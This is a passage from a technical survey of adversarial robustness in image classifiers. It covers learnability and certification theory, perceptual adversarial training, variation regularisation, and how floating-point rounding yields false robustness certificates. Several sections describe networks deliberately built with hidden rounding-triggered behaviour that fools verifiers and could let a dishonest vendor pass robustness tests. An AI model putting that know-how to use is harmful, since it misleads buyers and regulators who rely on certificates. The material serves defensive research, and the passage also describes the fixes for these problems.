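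A defender who can keep learning after deployment gets a broader guarantee. Suppose the defender sees every altered input that fools the classifier, learns its true label and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the class is fully robust, attackers can succeed at most L times, even if they keep changing their methods. For the 1,024 thresholds, the limit is ten successful attacks.

### Querying the classifier instead

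An auditor testing someone else's classifier has the opposite problem. The auditor knows the perturbation sets but can only submit inputs to the classifier and see the labels. Each query returns one label, so the auditor has to search for weak spots without the altered inputs that querying an attack would provide.

Ashtiani and colleagues call a class certifiable if an auditor can estimate the robust error of any classifier in it to any accuracy with a finite number of such queries. For each input x, they look for a witness set, which is a set of points whose labels determine whether the perturbation set contains any point with a different label from x. The same witness set has to work for every classifier in the class.

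If a classifier divides the plane with a straight line and the attacker can move an input anywhere within an ℓ1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions, five queries are enough to tell whether the attacker can change the input's predicted label. When the centre and all four corners get the same label, they lie on the same side of the line, so the whole diamond does too. To estimate the robust error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 738 random labelled inputs and 3,690 queries.

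An ℓ2 ball is a disc, which has no corners, so whichever points the auditor chooses, a line can cut off a thin sliver containing none of them. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no finite number of queries is enough, even if the auditor chooses each point after seeing the earlier answers. Their proof covers only deterministic auditors.

The auditor can avoid this problem by accepting some tolerance γ in the radius. The auditor can then query the corners of a polygon that contains the disc of radius 1 and fits inside a disc of radius 1 + γ. Eight corners are enough for a tolerance of 10%, and 23 for 1%. The measured error lies, up to sampling error, between the robust errors at radius 1 and radius 1 + γ.

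Tolerance doesn't help with some classes, such as the classifiers that label one point p positive and everything else negative. This class has VC dimension 1, but if every answer so far is "negative", p could still be any point the auditor hasn't tried, inside or outside the ball.

A perfect attack would find p immediately if p were a weak spot. The class has a Littlestone dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn from attack queries and impossible to certify from classifier queries. For thresholds the results are reversed:

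| Available information | All thresholds on a line | Classifiers with one positive point |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows the perturbation sets | learnable | learnable |
| Learner queries a perfect attack | no fixed number of queries is enough | learnable |
| Auditor knows the sets and queries the classifier | three queries per input, if the sets are intervals | no finite number is enough |

Ashtiani and colleagues also connected the two kinds of query by finding that many classes are robustly learnable from few examples if an attacker can always find existing weak spots with a small number of classifier queries per input. The 2026 results don't require such an attacker, but their learner may have to use a vote, while the 2020 learner returns a single classifier from the class.

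### Learning with tolerance

Tolerance can also make learning simpler. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) compare the learner's robust error at radius r with the lowest robust error the class can achieve at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. A defender rarely knows exactly how large a harmless change can be, so a small difference in radius may not matter.

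The first method resembles randomized smoothing. It randomly perturbs the training inputs, trains an ordinary classifier on them, and labels each new input by a vote over nearby points. If the attacker moves x by at most r, every point within γr of the altered input is within (1 + γ)r of x. A classifier that is robust at this larger radius labels all these points correctly, so the method has a region of correct labels to learn from. Without the extra γr of tolerance, this kind of method can fail.

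The number of examples it needs is proportional to the VC dimension and to (1 + 1/γ) raised to a power that grows with the dimension of the input space. If that power were exactly CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, a tolerance of 10% would give a factor of about 10³¹⁹⁹. A second, more complicated method avoids this, and the number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the input dimension.

The 2026 bounds don't depend on the input dimension and hold without tolerance. Tolerance can still allow simpler learners. But Hanneke and Shaeiri note that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner that always returns a classifier from the class fails, even with tolerance.

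### How much this applies to neural networks

These theorems cover the number of examples and queries needed, but mostly not the running time. A perfect attack on a ReLU network would have to solve exact verification, which is NP-hard. Montasser shows that robust learning is computationally efficient if a model that is robust on all the training examples can be found efficiently, but finding one is hard for neural networks.

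The bounds are also too large to be useful for modern networks. A network's VC dimension typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. With ten million weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 60d/m is far above 1, so the bound doesn't constrain the robust error.

The Littlestone dimension of networks with real-valued weights and inputs is infinite, because these networks can place a threshold anywhere along a single coordinate. On a computer it is finite. Ten million 32-bit weights allow at most 2^320,000,000 networks, and each mistake can rule out at least half of the remaining classifiers, so the dimension is at most 320 million. The impossibility result therefore doesn't strictly apply, but the guarantee that replaces it is too weak to help.

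A defender who programs PGD for a norm ball already knows the ball, because the projection step uses its formula, so the hidden threshold doesn't show that adversarial training must fail on norm balls either. Query access alone is a disadvantage when somebody else supplies the attack or when nobody can describe the perturbation set.

Drawing on the proofs, Hanneke and Shaeiri propose adversarially training several networks on random subsets of the data and combining their predictions to see whether this reduces robust overfitting. The training runs are independent, so a defender could do them in parallel, but each would take about as much computation per image as ordinary adversarial training.

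## What happens when practice departs from the perturbation model?

Certificates and adversarial training both depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. The attacker may make changes outside the perturbation set, the computer may round numbers that a proof treats as exact, and the user may think a certificate covers more than it does.

### Attacks outside the set

A certificate covers only the inputs inside the perturbation set. For the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, a verifier can prove robustness at (0, 0) for an ℓ∞ radius of 1. An attacker who moves x₁ to 1.3, outside that radius, makes the margin 2.5 − 2.6 = −0.1 and changes the prediction, but the certificate is still true.

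Changing the norm is enough to get outside the set. Cullen and colleagues show that in d dimensions, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of only

min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers all ℓ∞ changes of size up to r/√d, where d is the input dimension. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers all ℓ2 changes of length up to r. For example, a CIFAR-10 certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes up to a length of 0.031, because a longer change could fall entirely on one coordinate and exceed the ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ2 attacks on RobustBench are 16 times that length.

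Adversarial training gives no assurance outside the perturbation set either, because it trains only on the inputs that its attack returns. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, using five attacks whose changes people noticed about equally often. Two were ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The other three were StAdv, which warps the image slightly, ReColorAdv, which shifts its colours, and an attack on its JPEG-compressed form.

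A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 55.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 3.7% under ℓ2 attack, 4.6% under warping and 10.8% under the JPEG attack. Some of its robustness carried over to recolouring, where its accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary network. It classified only 0.5% of images correctly under every one of the five attacks.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measured how weather and image faults affect models certified with randomized smoothing. The average certified radius, which counts wrong predictions as zero, fell by up to 54% on CIFAR-10 images with added fog, frost or snow, or with altered brightness or contrast. Fine-grained faults such as pixel noise reduced it much less.

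This is probably because these models trained on Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, whereas fog changes large areas smoothly. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem with FourierMix, which randomly alters both coarse and fine patterns in the training images.

A certificate for a foggy image is still valid, but it covers only a small ball around that image. Fog also isn't chosen to be the worst case, so an attacker who could choose similarly smooth changes would probably do more harm.

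### Perceptual adversarial training

In Dai and Mittal's terms, a defender who wants to resist every invisible change has only partial knowledge of the attacker's perturbation function. One strategy is to find a better approximation of that function and train against it. Another is to make the network's output change smoothly, so that the loss rises only gradually when the attacker goes beyond the perturbations used in training.

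Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced, follows the first strategy. It measures the distance between two images with LPIPS, which runs both through a neural network and compares the activations in its layers. After rescaling, an image's activations form one long vector φ(x), and the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The perturbation set contains every image within a distance ε of x by this measure. Projecting onto such a set is difficult, so the attack used for testing instead maximises

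(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term penalises images outside the set, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a damaging image inside it. Training uses a faster version that keeps λ on a fixed schedule and sometimes produces an image slightly outside the set.

To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of images and asked whether the images in each pair looked the same. They compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of its pairs that people called different. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, the correlation was 0.94. Because this correlation uses averages for each attack, it is good evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of attack but weaker evidence about individual images.

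The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. "All four" is the share of images that the network classified correctly under all four of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring attacks. The last column gives accuracy under the perceptual attack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
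| ℓ∞ attack | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 attack | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT used none of the four attacks in training, but it did at least as well against all four as a network trained on the worst of them, in about a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version was the most robust, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than with ℓ∞ training. Using the network's own activations reduced this gap to about four points.

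However, the four attacks were not entirely new to PAT. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS set contains a large part of the other perturbation sets, so PAT's training was closer to training on a larger set than on an unrelated one. Patches lie outside the LPIPS set because they are visible.

PAT is also far from robust on its own perturbation set. The AlexNet version had only 9.8% accuracy under the perceptual attack, even though the attack was limited to half the distance used in training.

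Certifying such a set would raise another problem because the set, like the learned perturbation sets described earlier, depends on a neural network. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool that network as well as the classifier. For example, the certificate would not cover an invisible change that the network rated as large.

### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues followed the second strategy. In their setting, the defender trains on a perturbation set S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The network consists of a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier g. The variation of h over a set is the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in that set, averaged over the examples.

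The variation over T limits how much worse T can be than S. The worst input in S also belongs to T, so its features can't be far from those of the worst input in T. If g magnifies differences by at most K and the loss function magnifies them by at most ρ, then on average

worst-case loss over T − worst-case loss over S ≤ ρ · K · (variation over T).

The defender doesn't know T, so training reduces the variation over S instead. It looks for the network that minimises the average, over examples (x, y), of

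max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.

This works only if low variation over S also means low variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove such a link for certain linear feature extractors and norm balls, but not for neural networks. They also measured variation in 315 saved versions of their networks for each type of training. For networks trained on an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, doubling the radius multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. For networks trained on an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, adding an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 could multiply it by about 16, so low variation over S may guarantee little about variation over T.

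The table compares adversarial training without and with the variation penalty. "All attacks" combines the training attack with larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, warping and recolouring. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset, network and training attack | Clean | Under training attack | Under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.83% → 72.91% | 47.47% → 48.84% | 2.48% → 12.59% |
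| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.49% → 85.21% | 66.65% → 67.38% | 0.33% → 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 85.93% → 72.73% | 49.86% → 49.94% | 1.10% → 14.72% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.56% → 78.01% | 49.63% → 50.80% | 25.68% → 31.82% |

Clean accuracy falls by about 3 to 13 points. In the first row, most of the gain came from accuracy under warping, which rose from 4.38% to 18.62%. Accuracy under the larger ℓ2 attack fell slightly.

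Adding the penalty to PAT worked better. With half the LPIPS radius of the AlexNet version in the earlier table, the penalty raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. On both measures, the resulting network beat one trained on the worst of the four attacks.

At the full LPIPS radius, the penalty raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy under all four other attacks rose by only one point. The perceptual attack uses gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of the larger gain.

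Even the best of these networks fails on most images when the attacker can choose among four attacks, and none has a guarantee against any other attack. Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect attacks covers only the attack used in training. Dai and Mittal suggest that a defender who discovers a new attack could adapt an existing robust network to it using a few examples, but in 2022 they knew of no work on this.

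### Rounding errors in verifiers

A proof of robustness usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. Starting with 2²⁴ gives 0, because the computer rounds the sum back to 2²⁴ each time it adds a one.

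A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The result is then sound for a network that uses exact arithmetic, but it may not hold for the deployed network, which also rounds and may do so differently.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier extra neurons that compute sums like the ones above and change the network's predictions when the result differs from the expected one. One network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of addition. With the same software on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 98.11% when it classified images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it classified them one at a time.

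Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All eight passed on the easiest order-sensitive network, but all failed on a precision-sensitive one and on the hardest order-sensitive one. The last failure is less serious in practice, since none of the computing environments they tried triggered that network's hidden behaviour.

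Interval bounds are sound if the verifier matches the deployed network's precision, rounding and order of addition. Parallel hardware often varies that order, and the verifier would then have to cover the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard.

These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. The certifier in this test, by Tobler and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but it assumes that the network calculates with exact fractions, as the certifier itself does. Murray found false certificates for all three networks at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

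The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the network almost unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similarly altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

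Murray repairs the certifier by calculating the most that rounding can change the outputs anywhere in the ball and requiring that much extra margin. The two-ReLU network has a margin of 2.5 at (0, 0) and a Lipschitz constant of 2. A perturbation within an ℓ2 radius of 1.2 can reduce the margin by at most 2.4, so the usual check passes with 0.1 left over. If rounding could change the margin by 0.15, the new check would reject the input.

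The repaired certifier takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most networks. It lost more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of them. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the program that Murray tested.

### False certificates from smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a different problem with rounding. Its theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but rounding can leave traces of the original input in a copy's last digits.

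Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, demonstrate this with a classifier for a single number x. With a = 210/255, it answers 1 if the computer finds that

(x − a) + a = x,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the answer would always be 1. On a computer, noisy copies of a almost always pass the test, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although the majority answer changes at 0, only 0.82 away. The Clopper–Pearson bound that defenders normally use would give an even larger false radius of 1.9.

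The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein show that a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 can have 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Such a classifier can be built from standard linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest company could use one to pass an official robustness test if it knew the test images.

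Voráček and Hein also developed a sound smoothing procedure that assumes only a source of fair random bits. It is about as fast as the usual procedure for images with 8-bit pixels. The sound and unsound certificates were very similar on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) uses rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, and proposes interval arithmetic as a fix. For a defender who trains the network, rounding seems a small risk at the usual radii. The risk is more serious for a buyer or regulator who receives a network from someone with a reason to cheat.

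### What a certificate means to its user

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, even when the proof is correct. A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, and the true label, which is known for test images, is usually unknown after deployment.

Suppose an attacker moves the input to the two-ReLU network from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The margin is now −1.5, so the prediction is wrong. It stays wrong for every ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.75, so a verifier can certify this wrong prediction at a radius of 0.5.

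Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, and call this "security theater". They add that certified radii are often too small to rule out attacks that use invisible changes, and that a radius means little to users who don't know how far apart their natural inputs are. They also report that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to find adversarial examples.

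Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had defended certification by proving that, if the correct label never changes within the perturbation set, attacks within the set cannot push accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution below the certified accuracy, apart from sampling error. A proof therefore ends the cycle of breaking and repairing defences for attacks within the set.

Mangal and colleagues also consider a network that answers only when it can certify the received input at radius ε. An attacker limited to ε can't have changed the prediction on such an input, so they conclude that no certified input is an adversarial example. This seems to contradict Cullen and colleagues' theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input.

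Mangal and colleagues' theorem excludes attackers who move an input farther than the defender assumes, while Cullen and colleagues' theorem allows them. In the example, a defender who assumes that ε = 0.5 would accept the input (2, 0), even though the attacker had moved it by 2. Mangal and colleagues also count an input as adversarial only if the attack changed the prediction, so an input that the network already got wrong can still receive a certificate. They acknowledge that an attacker can make the network less useful by causing it to abstain.

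Mangal and colleagues regard norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A classifier that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to resist an attacker with more freedom, and methods for norm balls can often extend to other changes, such as rotations. However, the requirement doesn't suit every system. For example, an attacker who can only put a sticker on a traffic sign can't adjust every pixel of the camera's image.

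Cullen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that a certificate provides no inherent security. If a defender has good reason to trust the radius and the test data, a certified accuracy of 64% means that attacks within the perturbation set can't push accuracy below about 64%, which testing with attacks can't establish. Their warning about overconfident users is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with data privacy rather than with studies of people who use certificates.

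But Mangal and colleagues' reply does not settle whether real attackers will stay inside a norm ball. The experiments with warped images suggest that attacks outside the ball are easy and effective, at least against adversarially trained networks. A certificate is therefore much more useful for a system whose design limits what an attacker can change than for one that accepts any image a stranger uploads.
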